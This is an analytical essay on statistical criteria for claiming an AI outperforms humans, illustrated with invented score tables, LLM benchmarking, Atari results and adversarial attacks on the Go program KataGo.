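If people's scores vary at all, a system that always scores $c$ dominates them exactly when $c$ is at least their mean. The system's expected shortfall is $c$ for every share of the worst results. The people's expected shortfall is highest when the share is 100%, where it equals their mean, because adding better results to the worst ones can only raise the average. So the system is never behind if $c$ is at least the human mean, and if $c$ is lower, it is behind when all results count.

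For a system that gets the same score on every run, second-order dominance is the same as the average criterion, except that a tie in the mean counts as a win. The five readers average 70, so a system that always scores 71 dominates them, although two of the five do better. Small variation between runs changes little. A system that scores between 72 and 74 on every run also dominates, because even its worst run is above the readers' mean.

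The criterion also strongly favors the side with steadier scores. As under first-order dominance, the readers can dominate a system with a constant score only if the worst reader scores at least as high as the system. A system that always scores 51 is therefore incomparable with the readers, although four of the five outscore it by at least nine points.

### Steady over runs, uneven over conditions

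A system can also look steady because averaging hides differences between conditions. Suppose W gets the same four scores on every run. Its overall score is always 75, so it second-order dominates any group of people whose overall scores vary around a mean of 65. Yet it always scores 20 in condition 1, and when scores are compared across conditions, it fails the criterion at the first step. If condition 1 is a patient group, a steady overall score does not help those patients, and neither does running the system again.

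Averaging within each condition can also hide variation between runs. A system that scores 50 or 100 with equal probability in all four conditions averages 75 in each, so its distribution across conditions has no spread. Someone who uses it once still has an even chance of getting a 50. The human row has the same problem, because each entry is an average over many people and a patient usually sees one doctor.

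If the claim is that users can rely on a system, the most informative distribution is usually that of single results, with both conditions and runs varying as they would in use. The human distribution should then consist of single results from individual people. Averages within each condition are still useful for finding where a system is weak.

### When a dislike of variation is justified

Cen and colleagues name medical examinations, robotics and autonomous systems among the applications where limiting risk matters at least as much as raising the average. In these applications, a very bad result can do damage that good results elsewhere cannot repair, and often nobody checks the result before it takes effect. For anyone who weighs the scores in this way, X is a better choice than the humans, but W may not be.

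But a dislike of variation is not always prudent. The company that pays a clerk to correct invoices cares only about the total number of mistakes. If the scores are percentages of invoices read correctly and the four kinds are equally common, the company should choose W over X, because W's mean is 1.25 points higher. Requiring second-order dominance over its human staff would lead it to reject W, the system that saves it the most money.

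Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used second-order dominance to rank models for cases where weak answers matter. They scored 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions on eight automatic measures, such as similarity to the expected answer. To combine the measures, they replaced each score with its rank among all the models' answers and took a geometric mean, which gave each model a distribution of combined scores across instructions. Because exact dominance leaves some pairs unranked, they used a relaxed version that ranks every model.

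Their baseline was the mean win rate, which public leaderboards use, rather than the mean score itself. These are the ranks of some of the models:

| Model | Mean win rate | First-order ranking | Second-order ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Flan-T5 fell from the middle to last place. Nitsure and colleagues attribute this to its many very poor answers, which a win rate treats like any other loss. However, Flan-T5 was already eleventh in the first-order ranking, which gives no special weight to poor answers. Most of its fall therefore came from comparing whole distributions, and penalizing variation lowered it only one more place.

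As a check, Nitsure and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the answers, then ranked the models by second-order dominance on its judgments. Flan-T5 came eleventh. This ranking agreed fairly well with the other second-order ranking but not with the win-rate ranking. This supports the method only moderately, because the two rankings that agreed both used second-order dominance, and ChatGPT's judgments stood in for human ones.

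In a second experiment, Nitsure and colleagues tested whether five models produce toxic text. When they combined toxic and harmless prompts, the first- and second-order rankings were identical, so the second-order method's added penalty for variation made no difference.

They also warn against the common shortcut of ranking models by the mean minus the standard deviation, which can penalize a model for an excellent result. Scores of 40, 40, 40 and 100 are never worse than four scores of 40, but they have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 26, so the shortcut rates them at 29, below the 40 it gives the others. On one toxicity measure, attacks on people's identity in responses to harmless prompts, the shortcut put Llama 2 7B ahead of MPT 30B, while second-order dominance put MPT first. None of these experiments included a human reference, but the same calculations would work with human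 answers as a thirteenth entry.

### When the best results matter more

Variation helps anyone who can discard the failures. A programmer who tests every program an AI writes can keep the one that works. An attacker can do the same with attempts to break into a network, especially if the attempts are easy to repeat. Second-order dominance gives most weight to the worst results, but for dangerous abilities like this, the best results may matter most.

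The increasing convex order reverses this. It requires the AI to have at least as high an expected value as the humans for everyone whose valuation is increasing and convex, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. Guan and colleagues describe it as second-order dominance with gains and losses swapped. The AI passes if the mean of its best results is at least as high as the humans', whatever share of the results counts as best:

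$$\frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 Q_A(s)\,ds \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 Q_H(s)\,ds \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 up to, but not including, 1}.$$

With equal weights, we can again sort the scores, but now add them from the top:

| | Highest | Highest two | Highest three | All four | At least as high as humans throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 90 | 160 | 220 | 260 | |
| System W | 100 | 195 | 280 | 300 | Yes |
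| System X | 80 | 155 | 225 | 295 | No, behind at the first two steps |
| System Y | 95 | 170 | 235 | 280 | Yes |
| System Z | 91 | 163 | 225 | 270 | Yes |

The order of W and X is now reversed. If the test measured skill at breaking into four kinds of network and an attack needed a score above 80, W would succeed on three kinds, the humans on one and X on none. W's failure on the first kind would not protect the other three.

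Y and Z pass under both second-order dominance and the increasing convex order because first-order dominance implies both. Passing both does not imply first-order dominance. For scores of 50, 58, 75 and 95, the running totals beat the humans' at every step, whether added from the lowest score up or from the highest down, but the second-lowest score, 58, is below the humans' 60. When two sides have the same mean but different distributions, neither can beat the other under both orders. If the steadier side wins under second-order dominance, the more varied side wins under the increasing convex order.

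With the change of order, a system that always scores $c$ also has to meet a different standard. It passes only if $c$ is at least the best person's score, because the mean of the humans' best results approaches that score as the share gets smaller. The systems that always score 71 and 95 both second-order dominate the five readers but fail this test. A safety rule that raised an alarm only for second-order dominance would therefore flag a steady system slightly above the human mean and miss a system like W, which is far better than people at three tasks out of four.

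## Comparing condition by condition (partial orders)

The average criterion and both kinds of stochastic dominance allow a good result in one condition to make up for a bad result in another. Condition-by-condition dominance doesn't. If $a_c$ and $h_c$ are again the AI's and the humans' mean scores in condition $c$, the AI dominates when

$$a_c \ge h_c \ \text{ for every } c, \qquad a_c > h_c \ \text{ for some } c.$$

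The four invented systems have these leads over the humans:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Dominates humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System W | −20 | +25 | +25 | +10 | No |
| System X | +30 | +10 | +5 | −10 | No |
| System Y | +55 | −15 | +5 | −25 | No |
| System Z | +5 | +2 | +2 | +1 | Yes |

Z is the only system that passes, although it has the lowest mean of the four. W, X and Y are incomparable with the humans, because each leads in some conditions and trails in others. The four systems and the humans form ten pairs, and Z and the humans are the only pair in which one side dominates the other.

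### What an incomparable verdict establishes

"Incomparable" is a definite finding that each side is better in at least one condition. The overall winner therefore depends on how the conditions are weighted, and anyone who names a single winner has chosen weights, perhaps without noticing. More data wouldn't settle who wins overall, because the scores in the table already leave out chance variation.

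The verdict also helps in deciding whether to use both humans and AI. When the two are incomparable, assigning each condition to whichever does better produces a higher mean than using either alone, as in the earlier example of a hospital that used both Y and its doctors. But an employer who used Z would gain nothing by keeping humans for any of the four conditions.

*Can Agent Conquer Web?* (2025) tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, on web games. Atlas solved medium-difficulty Sudoku puzzles without errors in about two and a half minutes, roughly 4.5 times faster than the human baseline. In T-Rex Runner, which requires precise timing, it averaged 45.5 points, 11.7% of the human average of 388.9. In Flappy Bird it scored zero in all ten trials. Averaging 450%, 11.7% and 0% would put Atlas at 154% of human level, although it could hardly play two of the three games. It is much more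 accurate to call Atlas and humans incomparable, because each did better than the other on at least one game.

### Small gains everywhere or large gains in most places

One objection is that the criterion favors small, even gains over large, uneven ones. Z passes with leads of one to five points. A system that led the humans by 60, 40 and 30 points in the first three conditions but trailed by one point in the fourth would fail, though almost everybody would prefer it to Z.

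The objection is correct about which system to buy. A company that knows how common each condition is, and cares only about the total, should compare means and may well choose a system that fails the criterion. But the criterion ranks Z only above the humans and leaves the two systems incomparable with each other.

The claim that Z outperforms the humans needs no weights. It holds at every hospital, whatever its mix of patients, and will still hold if the mix changes. If the conditions are patient groups, no group does worse when Z replaces the doctors. W would raise the average by four times as much as Z, but would lower group 1's score from 40 to 20.

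The criterion also doesn't require scores in different conditions to share a scale, which matters when the conditions are as different as Sudoku and Flappy Bird. Squaring every score in condition 2 and leaving the other conditions alone would not change the results. First-order dominance is preserved under such a conversion only if the same conversion is applied to every condition.

An evaluator who finds the criterion too strict can allow a small deficit, such as two points in any condition. But that brings back part of the problem, because the evaluator then has to explain why two points is small and why it means the same in every condition.

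### How finely to divide the conditions

Whether Z dominates depends on how the evaluator divides cases into conditions. Z leads the humans by 91 to 90 in condition 4. Suppose this condition consists of two equally common kinds of case, on which the humans score 95 and 85 and Z scores 99 and 83. The means are still 90 and 91, but if the evaluator treats the two kinds as separate conditions, Z trails by two points on the second and no longer dominates.

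Splitting a condition can break dominance in this way, but it can't create it. If condition $c$ has parts $s$ that make up shares $v_s$ of its cases, then

$$a_c - h_c = \sum_s v_s\,(a_s - h_s).$$

If the AI does at least as well as the humans in every part, it does at least as well overall. So if it does worse overall, it must do worse in at least one part, however finely the whole is divided.

This assumes both sides face the same mix of cases within each condition. When the mixes differ, splitting the cases can reveal dominance that doesn't show in the raw averages. In the earlier example, where the hospital gave its AI mostly easy scans, the doctors trailed by 19 points overall but led by 5 points on both easy and hard scans.

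At one extreme, all the cases form a single condition, and the criterion is the same as the average criterion. At the other, each case is its own condition, and the AI fails if it always misses one scan that even a few doctors read correctly. Almost no system could pass that test, even one far better than every doctor.

A developer can therefore hide a weakness by merging a condition where the AI does worse than humans with one where it does better, and a critic can keep splitting conditions until the AI does worse in one of them. The best protection is to fix the conditions before anyone sees the results. It also helps to have a reason for each division. One good reason is that the results affect different people, since one patient's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. Another is that users can tell the cases apart in advance, because only then can they send the AI's weak cases to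 a human.

### Leads that hold for every plausible mix

The average criterion needs exact weights, and condition-by-condition dominance uses none. Often the evaluator knows something in between, for example that no condition makes up more than 40% of cases. The evaluator can then ask whether the AI leads for every mix in a set $\mathcal{W}$ of plausible weights:

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_c w_c\,(a_c - h_c) > 0.$$

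Such a set contains infinitely many mixes, but checking the most extreme ones is enough. The AI's lead under a blend of two mixes is the same blend of its leads under each, so it can't be lower than both.

X, for example, trails only in condition 4. If that condition has weight $w_4$, the worst case for X is that all the other cases come from condition 3, where its lead is smallest. Its overall lead is then

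$$5(1 - w_4) - 10\,w_4 = 5 - 15\,w_4,$$

which is positive when $w_4$ is below one third. X therefore leads the humans for every mix in which condition 4 has less than a third of the weight, however the other three divide the rest.

The same calculation gives W a limit of one third for condition 1. The limit was one half when the other three conditions were assumed to be equally common, so that assumption made W look safer.

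Now suppose that each condition makes up between 15% and 40% of cases. The extreme mixes give one condition 40%, another 30% and the remaining two 15% each, so there are 12 to check. The table shows each system's smallest lead over the humans across them.

| | Equal weights | Each condition between 15% and 40% | Any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System W | 10 | 2.5 | −20 |
| System X | 8.75 | 3.5 | −10 |
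| System Y | 5 | −5.5 | −25 |
| System Z | 2.5 | 2.05 | 1 |

With these limits, W and X also pass, and both have a larger guaranteed lead than Z. Z has an advantage only for someone who can't rule out very lopsided mixes. Y fails because the humans would be ahead if conditions 2 and 4 were common.

A set of real mixes also works. If the AI leads under the recorded patient mix of each of ten hospitals, it also leads under any blend of those mixes, such as the regional total. These blends form the convex hull of the ten mixes, just as a group's capability envelope is the convex hull of its members' skills.

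Someone still has to choose the limits, and a claimant could narrow them until the AI passes. But people who disagree about exact weights can often agree on a range, and a table like this one lets readers see how far the conclusion depends on that range. For most practical claims, using a range seems better than using exact weights or no weights.

### Counting the conditions won

Another way to relax the criterion is to require a lead in most conditions instead of all of them. The definition of superintelligence in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* includes such a count. Its coverage is the share of the $N$ task families in which the AI's standardized margin $m$ over expert teams reaches a chosen value $\zeta$, such as 2:

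$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{m(F_i) \ge \zeta\}.$$

Coverage must be at least 95%, but the same requirement includes a margin of at least $\zeta$ in every family, which would make coverage 100%. The paper notes the overlap and keeps the lower figure "as a reminder". As written, the definition therefore requires condition-by-condition dominance with a safety margin in each family.

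A definition that used only the 95% requirement would be much weaker. With 20 families, an AI could fail one of them completely and still count as superintelligent. If that family were planning over long periods or noticing its own mistakes, few people would accept the label.

Dividing conditions more finely can break dominance but not create it, yet it can raise the share of conditions won. W wins three of the four conditions, or 75%. If an evaluator split those three into 19 smaller conditions and W won each one, its share would rise to 19 out of 20, or 95%, with no change in its performance. A share of conditions won means little unless the conditions are about equally important.

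Average ranks, which many leaderboards use, have a different flaw. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, give an example with classifiers, which are programs that assign cases to categories:

| | Data sets 1 to 3 | Data sets 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

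When only classifiers 1 and 2 are compared, classifier 1 has the better average rank, 1.4 to 1.6. Adding classifier 3 changes their averages to 2.4 and 2.2, which puts classifier 2 ahead even though the scores of both are unchanged. Similarly, the release of a new model could reverse the ranking of an older model and a group of experts. It couldn't reverse a dominance result, because dominance depends only on the scores of the two sides being compared.

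### Several measures at once

Many comparisons use several measures of quality even within one condition. In the prostate study's larger group of patients, the AI found more cancers than radiologists did but also caused more needless biopsies. The evaluator then needs weights for the measures as well as for the conditions.

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues developed a method for this called generalized stochastic dominance. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, describe it as a compromise between two extremes. One extreme is to use a weighted sum of the measures, which always ranks the systems, but the ranking is dubious unless someone can justify the weights. The other is to rank one system above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and every data set, which needs no weights but leaves most systems unranked.

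The method has three inputs: each system's results on every data set, the weight of each data set (usually the same for all), and the type of each measure. For some measures, such as accuracy, the size of the difference between two values is meaningful, while for others, such as speed rated "slow", "medium" or "fast", only the order is.

The method then considers every way of valuing the results that is consistent with this information. A result that is better on one measure and no worse on the others must have a higher value. A larger improvement must add at least as much value as a smaller one. For instance, at a given speed, raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 must add more than raising it from 0.80 to 0.85. The valuations can differ on how much accuracy a faster answer is worth. One system dominates another if its expected value is at least as high under all of these valuations.

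A computer can check this with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. Let $q_1, \dots, q_d$ be the combinations of results that occur, and $p_A(q_k)$ and $p_B(q_k)$ the shares of data sets on which systems A and B obtain them. The unknowns $u_1, \dots, u_d$ are the values of the combinations, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The program finds

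$$\min_{u} \ \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_k\,\big(p_A(q_k) - p_B(q_k)\big)$$

subject to the rules about better results and larger improvements. In effect, it looks for the permitted valuation that is least favorable to A. If the minimum is zero or more, A dominates B.

Two of the earlier criteria are special cases of this method. If there is one measure and only the order of its values is meaningful, the method is first-order stochastic dominance. If the differences between values are also meaningful and the measure can take any value on its scale, the method amounts to comparing means.

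Like first-order dominance, the method ignores which data set each result came from. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with the accuracy and training speed of two invented classifiers:

| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Classifier Q | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

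P and Q are incomparable set by set, because Q is better on the first two data sets and P on the last two. But if we ignore the order, they have the same results except that Q has a 0.99 where P has a 0.96, so Q dominates. Ignoring the order is reasonable if the data sets are a sample of the problems a user might face. If they are groups of patients, it has the same drawback as first-order dominance, since patients in the fourth group would be worse off with Q.

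The usual output is the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates, which Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues call the GSD-front. In one experiment, they compared seven common types of classifier on 80 data sets. They treated the size of differences in accuracy as meaningful, and treated training time and running time as ordered categories. Random forests, simple decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers were undominated, and simple decision trees dominated the other four types. A separate comparison on each measure and data set eliminated none of the seven, and first-order dominance gave no statistically significant ranking of any pair.

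So the method can narrow a field without weights, though it may still leave several candidates. Simple trees beat XGBoost, a more elaborate tree-based method, a result the paper calls unexpected at first glance. The data came from OpenML, where users upload results obtained with all sorts of settings, so the data may not show each method at its best.

Human work can be one of the entries. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) used the method to compare human-written text with the output of five procedures for generating text from a language model. The comparison combined automatic measures, for which the size of a difference is meaningful, with human ratings, which only give an order. The researchers rated the texts themselves, so their ratings may differ from those of ordinary readers.

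The method can't rank the AI and the radiologists in the prostate study's larger group, because the permitted valuations include one that puts nearly all the value on finding cancers and another that puts nearly all of it on avoiding biopsies. The version by Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues can exclude such extremes by requiring every improvement to add at least a minimum value $\delta$. More pairs can then be ranked, much as with limits on the weights, but someone has to choose $\delta$.

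### Atari

The best-known claim of condition-by-condition superiority concerns video games. Since 2013, researchers have tested learning programs on games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, and 57 of these games became the standard list. Points in different games have no common unit, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score,

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{a - r}{h - r},$$

where $a$ is the program's score, $r$ the score of random play and $h$ that of a human reference player. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the reference player 30.5, so a program that scores 59.3 gets 200%.

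Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first program to beat the human reference in all 57 games. They compared it with MuZero, another program from the same company, DeepMind:

| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean human-normalized score | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| 10th percentile of games | 184% | 76% |
| 5th percentile of games | 117% | 0.03% |
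| Games above the human reference | 57 | 51 |
| Mean, counting scores above 100% as 100% | 100% | 89.9% |

MuZero has the higher mean and median, but it did no better than random play in some games, such as Venture. Like W in the invented table, it beats humans on average but falls far short of them in a few games. Agent57 resembles Z, with a lower mean but no game below the human level. The last row also expresses condition-by-condition dominance, since a capped mean can reach 100% only if the program is at or above the human level in every game.

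Normalization gives some games far more influence on the mean than others. MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, which adds 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games. In Skiing, the reference player is so close to perfect that the best possible score is only 108%. A program that improved from human level to perfect play in Skiing would raise its mean by 0.15 percentage points.

It also gives the humans the same normalized score, 100%, in every game. First-order, second-order and condition-by-condition dominance therefore all require the program to score at least 100% in every game and more in at least one. Agent57 meets all three criteria, and MuZero meets none.

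Agent57's claim has some limits. The system is a training method that trains a separate player for each game. Badia and colleagues reported the method's highest average score during training, which makes narrow wins more likely. Agent57 also needed a huge amount of practice. It passed the human reference in 51 games within 5 billion frames but took 78 billion to do so in Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

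### Which humans Agent57 outperformed

The human reference is the weakest part of the claim. Its scores come from a 2015 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses these scores and describes them as a professional's, while *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes them as a beginner's.

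Toromanoff and colleagues collected the human world records for 58 Atari games and converted them to the usual scale. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%, so in half of the games the record is at least 44 times as far above random play as the reference player's score. They also introduced a scale on which the record counts as 100%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of about 200% on the old scale and 4.2% on the new one. It outscored the reference player in most games but fell short of the record in nearly all of them, so a claim that it was superhuman would have held in most games only if the comparison was with the reference player.

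Time limits explain some of the gap. People set many of the records over several hours, while researchers usually stopped the programs after 5 or 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues' program, Rainbow-IQN, beat no records with a limit of 5 minutes, one with 30 minutes, and four with no limit. Even without a limit, its median score was only 3.1% of the record.

World records are a very demanding reference because each is the best result of many dedicated players, and different people hold the records in different games. A program could outplay every living person on the list as a whole and still trail a specialist in most of the games. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the usual reference may underestimate human ability, and treat it as a standard of "reasonable performance". Their result supports the claim that Agent57 plays every game on the list better than a competent player, but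 not that it plays any of them better than the best human.

Later programs learned much faster and scored higher. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a successor to Agent57. In Alien, where the human reference is 7,128 points, MEME scored 83,683 after one billion frames. Agent57 scored 3,094 after one billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported a mean of 10,077% within a billion frames, more than twice Agent57's final mean. It also used the world records as a reference, and its program beat them in 24 of the 57 games.

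Researchers still use the games where progress was slowest. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests a new program on ten of them, selected by Badia and colleagues, and reports four summary measures. One is the interquartile mean, which excludes the best and worst quarters of the results and so, across all 57 games, would leave out the six in which MuZero fell short. Another is the optimality gap, the average amount by which results fall below the human reference. The optimality gap is more relevant to a claim of superiority in every game, because it is zero only if no result falls below that reference.

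The result also depends on which versions of a game are counted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested programs on Atari games altered in ways that should make them no harder for people. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the player. Programs trained on ordinary Pong had learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's position, so they played worse against the easier opponent. Across 17 games and about 30 variants, every type of program tested lost a significant part of its score. In an earlier study, *HackAtari* (2024), one common type of program did worse on every variant tested, while people improved on all but the Boxing variant.

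If "Pong" includes the version with the lazy opponent, a program that beats people at the standard game may not beat them at Pong. But a program whose score drops can still outperform people. IMPALA, one of the types of program that Blüml and colleagues tested, stayed above the expert human reference on average across the variants. They also deliberately chose variants that were likely to expose shortcuts, so a random change to a game could typically lower scores by less.

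## Conditions that were never tested or that an opponent chooses

Agent57 beat the human reference in all 57 games on the standard list, but that doesn't guarantee it would win in the many other Atari 2600 games. Winning under every tested condition does limit how many losses there can be among all the conditions the claim covers, provided the tested ones are a random sample of them.

### What a clean record proves

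Suppose the AI would lose to humans in a share $q$ of all conditions. It wins a randomly drawn condition with probability $1-q$, and it wins $n$ of them in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit for $q$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, rounded. The exact limit for 57 wins is 5.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. After 100 operations without a particular complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

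The limit falls below 1% after 299 wins in a row and below 0.1% after 2,995. No number of wins brings it to zero, so a sample can't establish condition-by-condition dominance in the conditions outside it. An unbroken run of wins, like a win rate, doesn't measure margins, so it may not even establish a higher mean. An AI that leads by 2 points in 95% of conditions and trails by 50 in the other 5% has a lower mean than the humans, yet it would win 57 randomly drawn conditions in a row about one time in 19.

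The bound doesn't strictly apply to Agent57, because its developers knew the 57 games and could keep improving the program until it won all of them. Hand-picked conditions cause a similar problem, which more testing of the same kind doesn't fix. Suppose a system misreads scans from old machines, which a fifth of hospitals use, and the evaluator tests it only at hospitals with new machines. After it passed at 57 hospitals, the formula would say that it fails at no more than 5.1% of hospitals. After 5,700, that bound would fall to 0.05%, but the true figure would still be 20%.

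### When an opponent picks the condition

In a game, an AI's opponent looks for positions that the AI handles badly, whereas a medical AI's patients don't choose their diseases. If an AI fails in one condition in a thousand, random cases expose the failure once in a thousand times, but an opponent who knows about it can expose it every time.

The relevant comparison is then between each side's worst results. In the invented table, the AI passes this worst-case comparison if

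$$\min_c a_c > \min_c h_c.$$

The humans' lowest score is 40. X passes with a lowest score of 70, and Y and Z pass with 45. W fails with 20, even though it has the highest mean. Adding conditions can lower a measured minimum but never raise it, so a good worst-case score is always provisional.

In the board game Go, a program's average and worst-case results can be far apart. In 2017 an improved version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). If we treat those games as a random sample, the program would lose at most 4.9% of games against similar opponents playing in similar ways. None of its opponents in those games used the kind of attack that researchers later found against other top programs.

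### The attack on KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, and "visits" measure how much it searches.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later versions and deeper search.

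The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo to prevent this, and the patched program won all 1,000 games against the same adversary. By the rule for clean records, that adversary's true win rate was at most 0.3%, but the 1,000 wins gave almost no evidence about other opponents. When Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched program, the program lost all 1,048 games it played without search.

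The new adversary also beat KataGo without the patch, using 600 visits per move itself:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. More search helps, but the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, since the last two rows have only 50 games each. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

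The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the researchers, beat it convincingly in a game on the team's *Human games* page. So novices can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, a cycle like the one among the three dice. Ratings are misleading here too. The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, another program stronger than any human, without having trained against it. A player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be rated among the world's top 250.

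The adversary wins by building a small, safe group inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

In the discussion under the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation for why KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between neighboring points, so the network might count the empty points around a group by passing running totals along the stones. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can go round and include the same points repeatedly. As evidence, Wu found that breaking the ring usually corrected KataGo's judgment, even when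 the rest of the position stayed much the same.

Wu estimates that vulnerable large rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so a 95% chance of seeing one would require about 3,000 random games. But *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that an opponent can reliably create them.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help during play. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

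Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that this kind of play would certainly have won that match. His claim is speculation, but not far-fetched. Wang and colleagues cite another team whose trained opponent won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, at 800 visits.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

Beginners can learn to defend against the ring attack, so a program as strong as KataGo should be able to learn to do so too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The simplest, which KataGo's developers had begun using in December 2022, was to start a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. For the third,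 they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board.

| Defense | Losses to earlier attacks | Losses to an attack trained on the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A few percent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The last column gives results at 65,536 visits, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. All these attacks used a ring. Practice on ring positions also left it open to a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

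The nine rounds gave the program some protection. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. But a program that has learned to handle some rings still misjudges others that look much the same to a person.

Part of Wu's explanation is that convolution makes rings harder to judge. That may be true, but convolution can't be the whole cause, because the transformer doesn't use it and has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself rarely encounters large rings.

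In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 recorded games played by the original adversary. This result is encouraging but doesn't show that the weakness is gone, because in Tseng and colleagues' experiments, defenses that did well against old attacks failed against new ones.

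### Was KataGo ever superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues from these games that the best programs haven't surpassed people, since strong amateurs can beat them. One objection in the discussion is that a computer found the strategy, using 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, and people only carried it out. The essay's author replies that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. This reply seems right, because Pelrine had to apply the strategy in new positions and every move was legal.

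The other side holds that the claim was always about normal play. Ke says people who win this way have found a bug and haven't won on strength. In normal play, KataGo is still ahead of the best human, though perhaps by less than many people assumed. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with two extra stones at the start. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts their value at about 17 points. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Both margins are smaller than the head start. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute on Shin's time, while Shin had five hours per game.

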